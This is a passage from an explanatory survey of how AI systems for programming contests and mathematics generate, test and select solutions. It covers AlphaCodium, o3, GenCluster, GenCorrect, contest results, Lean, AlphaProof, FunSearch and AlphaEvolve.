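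With a fully trained model, the same type of search solves 38 of the 50 problems. The engine and the type of search appear to be the same, so training probably accounts for the 11 additional solutions. Giving AlphaGeometry2's engine random points on the same problems, with the same number of attempts, would show how many of the first 11 also depended on training.

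## How do later programming systems generate and select?

AlphaCode never revises a program. If a sample fails one example test, the system discards it, including any parts that were right, and writes the next one from the problem statement. Later systems still write many programs and run them, but they also repair failed programs, learn from test results during training, have a model compare finished programs in pairs, and use the judge's verdicts to write the next batch.

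### Repairing a program

AlphaCodium, which Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman presented in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* (2024), takes a general language model such as GPT-4 through a fixed series of steps. The model first restates the problem as notes and explains why each example input leads to its output. It then sketches a few solutions in ordinary language, picks one and writes some extra tests before writing a program. AlphaCodium runs the program on the example tests, gives the model any failure and prompts it to correct the program.

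AlphaCodium's model writes extra tests along with their expected outputs, some of which may be wrong. Changing a correct program to pass a wrong test would break the program. AlphaCodium therefore keeps a list of trusted tests, which starts with the examples in the problem statement and grows each time the program passes an extra test. When the program fails an extra test, the model may revise the program, but the system accepts the revision only if it still passes every trusted test.

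GPT-4 solved 19% of the CodeContests validation problems with a single well-designed prompt and 44% with AlphaCodium's procedure, with five attempts per problem in both cases. Each AlphaCodium attempt takes 15 to 20 model calls, so five take about a hundred. AlphaCode's best result on its validation problems was 34.2%, with a million samples per problem. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than AlphaCode's, which explains much of the difference between AlphaCode and AlphaCodium, but the rise from 19% to 44% is due to the procedure.

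Planning in words doesn't help every model. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write an editorial, an explanation of the solution, before coding each of 83 contest problems. The models solved 23.1% of the problems on average, compared with 23.2% without an editorial. DeepSeek-R1 gained 16.9 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.6. An editorial by the problem's setter or tester raised the average to 37.7%. So the models often lacked the right idea, which is hard to get from a failed test. Even with the right idea, they usually failed to write a working program.

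S\*, which Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues published in 2025, samples several programs in parallel and repairs each one over a few rounds, using the results of the example tests. It then compares the repaired programs in pairs to choose among them. For each pair, the model writes an input on which the two programs should give different outputs, the system runs both, and the model judges which output is right.

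The Backspace problem shows why comparing outputs is easier than judging the code. One wrong program prints YES when *t* is the end of *s*, and another prints YES when *t* is any unbroken piece of *s*. On "abc" and "a", the first prints NO and the second prints YES. To choose between these outputs, the model only has to work out whether someone typing "abc" can end up with "a", which involves three key presses. AlphaCode's clustering cannot determine which output is right.

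With S\*, the small model GPT-4o mini beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by 3.7 percentage points on LiveCodeBench.

### Learning from test results

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For contest problems, developers train such models by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that pass a test suite. Automatic checking is therefore part of training, whereas AlphaCode used it only afterwards.

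Ginsburg's team at NVIDIA gives an exact recipe. At each training step, a 30-billion-parameter model called Nano-CC writes 16 answers to each of 64 problems. A program compiles and runs each answer and gives it a reward *r* of 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise. The training then compares each answer *y*<sub>*i*</sub> with the average of the other 15. Leaving out some scaling and a limit on the size of each change, it moves the parameters in the direction

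$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\Bigl(r_i - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\Bigr)\,\nabla \log P(y_i).$$

If four of the 16 answers pass, each of them gets a weight of 1 − 3/15 = 0.8, and each failure gets −4/15, or about −0.27. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the four that passed and less likely to write answers like the twelve that failed. GOLD, the method used in AlphaCode's training, also weighted solutions unequally, but it favoured those to which the model already assigned high probability, whereas this method favours those that pass.

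If all 16 answers fail or all 16 pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 20 tries, the figure is 56%. The method therefore improves the model mostly on problems it can already solve occasionally.

Reinforcement learning added little to the performance of NVIDIA's Nano-CC. The model's score for a single sample on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) rose from 21.7% to 46.7% when it learned to imitate answers written by a stronger model, and then to 48.5% with reinforcement learning. Ginsburg's team suggests that this is partly because the answers are long, at up to 255,000 tokens, and a single pass or fail at the end gives little information about which part was wrong.

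### OpenAI's test of a pipeline against a better model

OpenAI relied far more on reinforcement learning. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares two of its systems. o1-ioi is a reasoning model with a hand-built selection pipeline similar to AlphaCode's, while o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning and has no such pipeline.

The IOI suits this comparison because it gives partial marks. Each of its six problems is worth 100 points, split into subtasks with easier limits, such as shorter inputs. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their score on each subtask is the best that any of those programs achieved.

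For the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs per subtask. The model wrote test generators and validators, and the system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It then clustered the programs by their outputs on 256 such inputs. It scored each program with a trained scoring model, deducted points for errors on the generated inputs and failures on the examples, and averaged the scores within each cluster, whereas AlphaCode ranked clusters by size. Every submission from a cluster lowered that cluster's score, which spread the attempts across clusters. OpenAI tuned these penalties by simulating earlier olympiads.

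The system made limited use of the judge's verdicts. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it discarded programs for harder subtasks if their outputs on the easy inputs differed from that solution's.

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. Submitting all 10,000 programs would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The pipeline therefore gained a little over a quarter of the points that separate random selection from submitting every program.

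On simulated Codeforces contests, where the systems could make ten submissions per problem, El-Kishky and colleagues estimated these ratings:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a model without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without the pipeline | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full pipeline | 2214 | 98th |
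| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Most of the pipeline's gain came from its simplest part, rejecting programs that fail the printed examples, which added 285 points. Clustering and scoring added another 122. Moving to o3 added more than both combined.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems, which were newer than the model's training data. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem from one prompt, without splitting the problem into subtasks, and submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. These scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold.

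El-Kishky and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the hand-built pipeline unnecessary. The result shows that a better model can beat a weaker one with a pipeline, but not that selection had stopped mattering. On Codeforces, o3 still ranked its samples with a trained scoring model. The team published how many of o3's 1,162 samples were right on each of 102 problems, and adding these results up gives the following:

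| How o3 submits | Problems solved, of 102 |
|---|---|
| One random sample | about 46 |
| Ten random samples | about 62 |
| Ten samples chosen by the scoring model | 73 |
| All 1,162 samples | 79 |

The scoring model closed about two-thirds of the gap between random and perfect selection. On problem 1916E, for example, six of the 1,162 samples were correct. Ten random picks would have included one of them about 5% of the time, but the scoring model ranked a correct program first. On problem 2002F2, seven samples were correct, but all ten submissions failed.

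### Checking with a slow program

During training, o3 also learned to check its own work. When the examples aren't enough to test a solution, it often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to get right easily, and compares the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

For Backspace, the slow program can try every combination of typing a letter or pressing the key instead, which is only 1,024 combinations for a string of ten letters. If the model ran both programs on random short strings, the tail-end program would soon give a wrong answer. A reasoning model can therefore remove, within one sample, a false positive that AlphaCode's example filter would have let through. The comparison can't catch a misread problem statement, because the model would build the same misunderstanding into both programs.

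Current models also generate and check solutions. An article on the Chinese news site NetEase, *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), describes a small trial with a game problem from a Codeforces round of 21 November 2026. Only one of the 519 contestants had solved it, after almost 110 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote a solution in 12.5 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. The two programs' outputs matched those of a slow brute-force program on 10,000 small cases and matched each other on six large ones.

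Claude Opus 5.5 had no tools in that run. It gave no solution and ended its answer with a command to write and run a brute-force program that would test its guess. The trial is weak evidence about which model is best, because each model had one run and different tools, and Codeforces did not judge the answers. But the trial does show how much a model that has learned to check its work can depend on being able to run code.

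### Selection by tournament

Hand-built selection still helps models that already reason at length. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, an NVIDIA pipeline for models that anyone can download. The team ran it with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), after the contest.

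GenCluster draws 5,000 programs for each of the olympiad's 39 subtasks and clusters them by their outputs on 100 generated inputs, as o1-ioi does. The clusters then compete in a tournament, each represented by its program with the longest reasoning. In each match, the language model reads the problem and two programs and picks the better one. Each cluster plays ten matches against random opponents, and the system ranks the clusters by wins. It submits programs from the top clusters in turn, beginning with the last subtask, which is usually the hardest.

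Samadi and colleagues tried other rules on the same 5,000 programs per subtask, always with 50 submissions per problem:

| Rule for choosing what to submit | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning, no clusters | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random programs | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, with a random program from each cluster | 406.49 |
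| Tournament, with the longest reasoning from each cluster | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of choosing from the largest cluster first did no better than chance here. On olympiad subtasks, correct programs are often so rare that many clusters of incorrect programs are larger.

Submitting the programs with the longest reasoning was enough for o3 to pass the 2024 gold threshold, but it was the worst selection rule for gpt-oss-120b. Within a cluster, however, choosing the program with the longest reasoning scored about 40 points more than choosing at random, possibly because a model also reasons at length when it fails to solve a problem, and clustering has already separated most of those programs from the correct ones.

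Suppose that a subtask's tournament has one right cluster and 1,000 wrong ones, and that the model picks the right program in 80% of its matches but chooses at random between two wrong ones. If each cluster plays ten matches, the right one wins eight on average. By luck alone, about 11 wrong clusters win nine or ten, and another 44 win eight, so a right cluster with eight wins would rank between 12th and 56th. If each cluster played only one match, about 500 wrong clusters would tie with the right one.

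In the real data, the best program was in the top 50 clusters on 35 of the 39 subtasks. Playing more than ten matches hardly improved the score. Random errors would average out over more matches, so the model probably picks some of the same wrong programs repeatedly. Samadi and colleagues warn that such a judge can respond to style or length instead of correctness.

GenCluster scored 446.75 points in a single run, narrowly passing the gold threshold of 438.3. Generating the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about another 7.3 billion.

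### Feedback from the judge

In GenCluster, a submission can end work on a subtask but can't improve later programs. GenCorrect, from Ginsburg's team, uses the results of its submissions to guide the programs it writes next. It makes five rounds of ten submissions per problem, reaching the limit of 50.

In the first round, the model writes up to 200 programs from the problem statement alone. The system compiles them and chooses ten that differ as much as possible. It measures similarity by how many short runs of tokens two programs share, much as Lertbanjongngam and colleagues did when they compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones. Starting from one program, it repeatedly adds the candidate *c* that is least like its nearest neighbour in the set *C* already chosen:

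$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\,\bigl[1 - \operatorname{sim}(c, z)\bigr].$$

Suppose the set has two programs so far. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to these programs has a distance of 0.1 to the nearer one. A second candidate, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, has a distance of 0.5 to the nearer one, so the system adds the second candidate. Once the set has ten programs, the system groups each remaining program with the most similar of the ten and submits one program from each group. It chooses that program with a simple rule that favors programs that look complete and are longer.

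These groups are based on the text of the programs, whereas AlphaCode's are based on what the programs do, so two of the ten may behave identically. But comparing text needs no test inputs, and programs that look very different are more likely to use different algorithms, so the model gets more information from their scores.

The judge returns a score for every subtask, and GenCorrect keeps the best score so far on each one. In the next round, it gives the model these scores, the strongest program, and three other programs chosen to cover the remaining gaps. The model must choose one subtask that still has points available and write a new program for it. It may borrow from the earlier programs.

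Ginsburg's team first tested GenCorrect on the problems of the 2025 olympiad, with Nano-CC and with Ultra-CC, a version of a 550-billion-parameter model that the team had trained further on contest problems. The single-sample scores are averages of 1,000 runs, and the other scores are averages of five:

| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 291 | 304 |
| GenCorrect, after round 1 | 360.6 | 343.9 |
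| First round to pass the gold threshold of 438.3 | 4 | 3 |
| GenCorrect, after round 5 | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| Best of 200 samples on every subtask, with no submission limit | 461 | 505 |

Ultra-CC's first ten submissions scored about 160 points less than a perfect choice from 200 samples would have. By the fifth round, with feedback, it had made up nearly all of that difference. Crude selection matters less when the system can see the result and try again. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from feedback, because each round also added 200 programs and ten submissions.

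The judge in the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives less feedback, only accepting or rejecting each program. Ultra-CC solved 9.0 of the contest's problems in the first round and 9.6 in the second, then stopped improving. Ginsburg's team suggests that accept-or-reject verdicts give the model too little information.

### The 2026 olympiad

For the IOI in August 2026, the NVIDIA team ran GenCorrect during the contest, before the problems were public. The first four rounds worked as before. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. It also wrote 50 generators and validators for test inputs and a script that scored programs by the rules of each subtask. The system ran every program on 100 valid inputs, ranked the programs with the script and submitted the top ten.

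To generate so much output within the time limit, the team stored the model's numbers with fewer bits. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its single-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. The run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips.

The system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives. The IOI didn't supervise the unofficial run or include it in the rankings, although the system used the contest's submission platform, had no internet access and followed the same limits on time and submissions as the human contestants. Ginsburg's team says that the system and the contestants did not have equal resources.

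After the contest, the team ran the standard five rounds of 200 programs five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest-scoring run would have finished just behind Xu. The live score lies within this range, so it can't show whether the 1,000 programs in the last round helped.

A year earlier, an undisclosed OpenAI system had scored almost the same, 533.29, but Samadi and colleagues place it only sixth, behind a top human score of 591.23. The gold threshold fell from 438.3 points in 2025 to 361.12 in 2026, so the 2026 problems were probably harder for people, but the models had also improved. Even NVIDIA's later system would have trailed the 2025 winner by about 90 points.

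### Fewer programs, longer reasoning

NVIDIA's model generates 1,800 programs per problem, in four rounds of 200 and one of 1,000, compared with up to a million for AlphaCode. Counting tokens changes the comparison, because AlphaCode's programs have at most 768 tokens, while NVIDIA's model reasons at length before writing each program.

| System | Candidates per problem | Tokens written per problem |
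|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | up to 1,000,000 | at most 768 million |
| o3 at the IOI | 1,024 | not published |
| GenCluster | about 32,500 | about 1.2 billion, plus as many for the tournament |
| GenCorrect, live run | 1,800 | about 152 million |

The last figure is an estimate that assumes the model's answers were as long in the live run as on the 2025 problems, where they averaged 84,244 tokens. It leaves out the tokens for the test generators and scripts. AlphaCode would have generated as many tokens if its programs had averaged 152 tokens, which is plausible for short contest programs.

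The two systems may therefore have written similar amounts of text, but GenCorrect divided its text among about 1/550 as many candidates. The computation per token was also of the same order, since Ultra-CC uses about 55 billion of its parameters for each token and AlphaCode's largest model has 41 billion. AlphaCode used its computation to generate a huge number of separate guesses, while the reasoning models use theirs to work out and test each guess.

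Like AlphaCode, all these systems draw many samples, run some of them and choose a few to submit. A model still generates test inputs in o1-ioi, GenCluster and the last round of GenCorrect's live run, but validators now remove the illegal inputs that AlphaCode tolerated. GenCluster and o1-ioi also cluster samples by output, as AlphaCode did.

Later designers dropped AlphaCode's practice of submitting from the largest cluster first. They also dropped its random tags and ratings, which added variety to the output of a model that wrote without planning. A reasoning model already produces different attempts at different lengths. Some of the filtering on example tests now happens while the model generates a sample, because a model that can run code tries the examples before it answers. AlphaCode drew its samples independently, but GenCorrect's second round depends on the scores of the first, so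 it can't draw all its samples in advance.

### The ICPC and AtCoder finals

Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the 12 problems at the September 2025 ICPC World Finals, an annual contest for university teams. This would have placed it second among the 139 teams. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their solutions based on all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed that it had accepted the programs but did not examine the system behind them.

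Gemini also solved a problem that no team had solved. The task was to send liquid through a network of ducts to fill a set of reservoirs as fast as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so a program can't try all of the infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority. For fixed priorities, a standard technique finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem from game theory then turns the original problem into a search for the priorities that restrict the flow most, which a program can find by repeatedly narrowing a range. Generating many programs helps with such a problem only if the model has a fair chance of reaching an idea like this one.

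OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), it had the same problem sheets and five-hour limit as the students, and an official judge evaluated its submissions. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and an experimental model solved the last with its ninth submission.

The next summer, OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match at the finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 8,300 points. The site judged submissions during the contest, and each wrong attempt added a five-minute penalty. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems. The best human scored 4,300 points, and no human solved the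 third or fifth problem.

The system took hours to solve the two problems worth the most points. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at both, and it solved the first after about three. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said that in earlier contests it had usually finished everything within an hour. He described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, without internet access, with a small program around it to scale up computing during the contest. OpenAI sponsored the event and has published little else about how the system chooses what to submit, so we can't tell from this result how much selection the strongest models still need.

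AtCoder also has a heuristic division, where the task is an optimization problem too hard to solve exactly. The judge scores each program, and the highest score wins. Scores help a program that searches, because they show whether a change was an improvement, whereas most wrong programs in an ordinary contest look equally wrong. They also make it possible to tune a program to the judge's inputs. AtCoder therefore decided the final ranking in 2026 by running each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs, according to its *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

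Machines quickly caught up with people in AtCoder's heuristic contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent placed 21st among 1,000 people in an ordinary contest in May 2025. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model by about 9.5% after ten hours at that year's finals. Sakana AI's agent later won a four-hour heuristic contest against 804 people, using an algorithm that outperformed the one the problem setters had intended.

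OpenAI's system won the 2026 heuristic final too, although the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guesses that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

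## Does the method work with other kinds of checker?

Some wrong programs pass AlphaCode's tests, and AlphaGeometry's engine can't prove a theorem that requires rules it lacks. Researchers have also paired language models with a proof assistant, with programs that return a score, and with other language models acting as judges. The table orders all five kinds of checker from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

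| Checker | What the model writes | What acceptance guarantees | Credit for partial progress | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (AlphaProof) | Steps of a formal proof | The formal statement is a theorem | Yes, it shows what remains to prove | A statement that differs from the intended one |
| Deduction engine (AlphaGeometry) | Extra points | The goal follows, if the rules and the drawing are right | No, though new facts remain usable | A faulty translation, or a case absent from the drawing |
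| Score (FunSearch, AlphaEvolve) | A program | The program reached that score | Yes, a higher score | Anything the score leaves out |
| Test suite (AlphaCode) | A program | Right outputs on the tested inputs | No | Mistakes on other inputs |
| Language model (olympiad proofs) | A proof in ordinary language | Nothing for certain | Yes, marks from 0 to 7 | Plausible errors |

### What Lean checks

Lean is a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a program that checks them. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proof-writing service, explains that Lean's core program, the kernel, checks a proof step by step against the stated theorem. Unlike DDAR, which is tied to one subject, Lean can express statements from most areas of mathematics if someone has written the necessary definitions.

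People usually build a Lean proof with commands called tactics. Suppose the theorem is that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two smaller ones. One is that 0² + 0 is even. The other is that if *n*² + *n* is even, then so is (*n* + 1)² + (*n* + 1). The last expression equals *n*² + *n* + 2(*n* + 1), so a tactic for algebra can prove the second goal. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

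Lean returns an error immediately if a tactic doesn't apply, so a prover can check that each step is legal before trying the next, whereas AlphaCode could test only complete programs. But a legal step can still make the proof impossible to finish. For example, if the goal is "*A* or *B*", Lean will accept a tactic that commits the proof to *A* even if only *B* is true.

Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, and the formal statement may not be what its author meant. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. A translator who forgets this might write that *a* − *b* + *b* always equals *a*, which is false when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. Contradictory premises are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and Lean will accept the proof. AlphaGeometry has some protection against this, since its engine needs a diagram and no diagram can satisfy contradictory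 premises.

Developers keep the statement separate from the proof so that people know which part they have to read. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math describe a prover that writes the formal problem in one file and the attempted proof in another. A mathematician who trusts Lean needs to read only the first. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues score Lean proofs using a tool called Comparator, which they say stops a model from changing the meaning of the statement.

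Lean can also express properties of programs, so in principle it could replace AlphaCode's tests. For the Backspace problem, the theorem would be that the program prints YES exactly when some choice of letters to replace with Backspace turns *s* into *t*. A proof would cover every pair of strings, while tests cover a few hundred at most. It wouldn't show that the program finishes within two seconds unless the theorem also included a limit on running time. Someone would also first have to translate the contest's English problem into Lean correctly.

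### How AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs

AlphaProof combines a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero. Lean has few human-written proofs to learn from, so Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, and it translated around a million. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on each one that Lean verified, which helped it with harder problems. In the weeks before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements in this way.

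Mistranslated problems are still useful for training because the model can either prove or disprove a statement. If Gemini mistranslates a problem, the resulting statement may be false. A verified disproof of it is still correct mathematics, and the model can learn from it as well as from a proof. In a contest, a proof of the wrong statement would earn nothing.

AlphaGeometry trained on data generated entirely in advance, whereas AlphaProof's training data grew as it improved. AlphaProof's method resembles rewarding a programming model for passing tests, but its checker is far less likely to accept a wrong solution than tests are.

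domrigby (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper*, summarises an account of the search by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which each move is a tactic. The search builds a tree in which each node is an unfinished proof, and it spends more effort on branches that look promising.

Some tactics, such as induction, leave several goals, all of which the system must prove. The search therefore judges such a tactic by its hardest goal. Suppose one tactic leaves a single goal that looks five steps from a proof, and another leaves two goals that look two and nine steps away. The second tactic counts as nine steps away, so the first is better. AlphaGeometry's search had no comparable measure of the distance to a proof.

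Many olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. The first problem of the 2024 IMO asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum

$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor$$

is a multiple of *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down to a whole number. For such problems, AlphaProof generates candidate answers and then tries to prove or disprove each. "All whole numbers" is a natural guess, but it fails at α = 1 and *n* = 2, where the sum is 3. The right answer is the even numbers. If α = 2*m*, the sum is *m* × *n* × (*n* + 1), which is always a multiple of *n*.

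AlphaProof continued to train during the contest by generating variations of each problem and learning from its proofs of them until it found a full solution to the original. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours, but AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

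The two systems' 28 points all came from complete solutions. Human contestants often earn a point or two for useful work on a problem they can't finish. A prover that reports only finished proofs can't earn those points, although the goals left unproved in Lean show how far it got.

The full AlphaProof paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the team acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

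### From contest problems to open ones

Later systems need less special machinery. *Eureka* reports that in the AlphaProof Nexus study, an agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop, in which a model wrote a proof, Lean checked it and the model tried again, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. Such a loop would not have worked well for AlphaCode, because a failed example test gives little hint about which line to change, while Lean's errors point to the step that failed.

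The Eureka service runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model that anyone can download, without training it for the task. A user submits a Lean file with the word "sorry" wherever a proof is missing and receives the completed file. The service proved 670 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formal versions of problems from an American undergraduate contest. It also completed 850 of 866 tasks that require verified programs. The model spent 86% of the running time writing and Lean spent 9% checking, so a faster checker would save little time. In geometry, though, faster engines made much larger searches possible.

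New research results are harder to prove. Every few months, Dekoninck and colleagues take results from recent mathematics papers and have models prove them in Lean. On the 53 statements in the September 2026 set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 39.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. A reviewer kept only statements whose proofs looked feasible in Lean, so these are not the hardest results. The reviewer also checked each formal statement against the paper, which is the one step Lean can't do.

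The largest search so far to end in a Lean check is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

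OpenAI gave the problem to groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. This covered both possible answers, just as AlphaProof can either prove or disprove a statement. A smaller team of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result.

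OpenAI encouraged the groups to follow different approaches. After a while, staff used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The group that succeeded had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, about 170 times the most that AlphaCode could write for one problem.

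The agents first found a proof in ordinary mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing a Lean version and verifying it. Lean served as a final check on a long argument that a human would need far longer to referee, whereas in AlphaProof it guided the search step by step. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gives mathematicians confidence in the result. They still have to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the Clay Institute's wording, but this takes much less work than refereeing the proof.

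### Programs that compete for a score

Some problems have better and worse answers rather than right and wrong ones. FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used a language model to write programs for such problems. One was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. It asks for the largest collection in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Any collection that meets this condition is called a cap set. With *n* = 4, the lists correspond to the 81 cards in the game Set, and the largest collection without a matching three has 20 cards.

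With *n* = 8 there are 6,561 lists, too many to try every collection. In FunSearch, the model wrote only a short function that gives each list a priority. A fixed program then built the collection by going through the lists in order of priority and adding each one that formed no forbidden three with two lists already chosen. The score was the size of the final collection.

The loop works as follows:

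1. The system picks a few of the better functions from a database and puts them in a prompt.
2. The model writes a new function in the same style.
3. The fixed program runs the new function and counts the resulting collection.
4. If the function ran without an error, the system stores it with its score.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for *n* = 8, where the largest known until then had 496. Any two lists determine the only third list that would complete a forbidden three, so a program can check the result by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in the collection. This settles whether the collection is valid, but showing that 513 is impossible would take a proof.

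A score lets a search build on partial success, which AlphaCode's filter did not allow. Suppose a good program needs ten separate improvements, and a model has a 1 in 100 chance of making any given one on each try. If the checker accepts only the finished program, and each attempt starts afresh, all ten must appear at once, which happens once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. If each improvement raises the score and the system keeps it, about 1,000 tries are enough on average. Real problems are less simple, because some improvements lower the score until others are added.

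AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs in any language. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones. The user normally supplies the evaluator, the program that scores them. One of AlphaEvolve's early results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49.

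If AlphaEvolve always built on the best program, its population would soon fill with near-identical programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it can avoid this by splitting the population into "islands" that evolve separately, or by keeping the best program of each type, where type depends on features such as length and complexity. AlphaCode's random tags also added variety, but AlphaCode picked them before sampling, with no information about which programs had done well.

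The evaluation on encryption code also includes a yes-or-no check for correctness. The system compiles and scores each new program, and returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. Without the correctness check, a fast program that gives wrong answers could win. An evaluator can also omit subtler requirements. If a scheduling program were scored on the average waiting time of the jobs it finished, it could do well by never starting the long ones.

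*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how specialists work with AlphaEvolve, found that writing down the goal took much of the effort. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and a way to score the results. The specialists spent many months uncovering constraints they hadn't thought to state, so that high scores would go to valid solutions. The AlphaCode team faced the same problem when it added tests, but a contest comes with an official set, while users searching for something new have to work out what to check as they go.

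### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

On the 2025 IMO problems, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points with proofs in ordinary language. No program could confirm such a proof line by line, so people did the final check. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that IMO coordinators graded and certified its result by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI didn't enter the competition and evaluated its model itself, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

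Willison thought this much more impressive than the 2024 result, because a single model had worked within the time limit and nobody had translated the problems first. But it came with a weaker guarantee and less openness than the 2024 result. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reports that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had revealed little about how the models worked. Outsiders could read the finished proofs but couldn't tell how many candidates the systems had written or how they had chosen among them.

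Others published methods that reach the same score. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it. They ran the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, without special training. It is close to AlphaCodium's loop for programs, except that it relies on a model's criticism, which may be mistaken, instead of the results of running tests.

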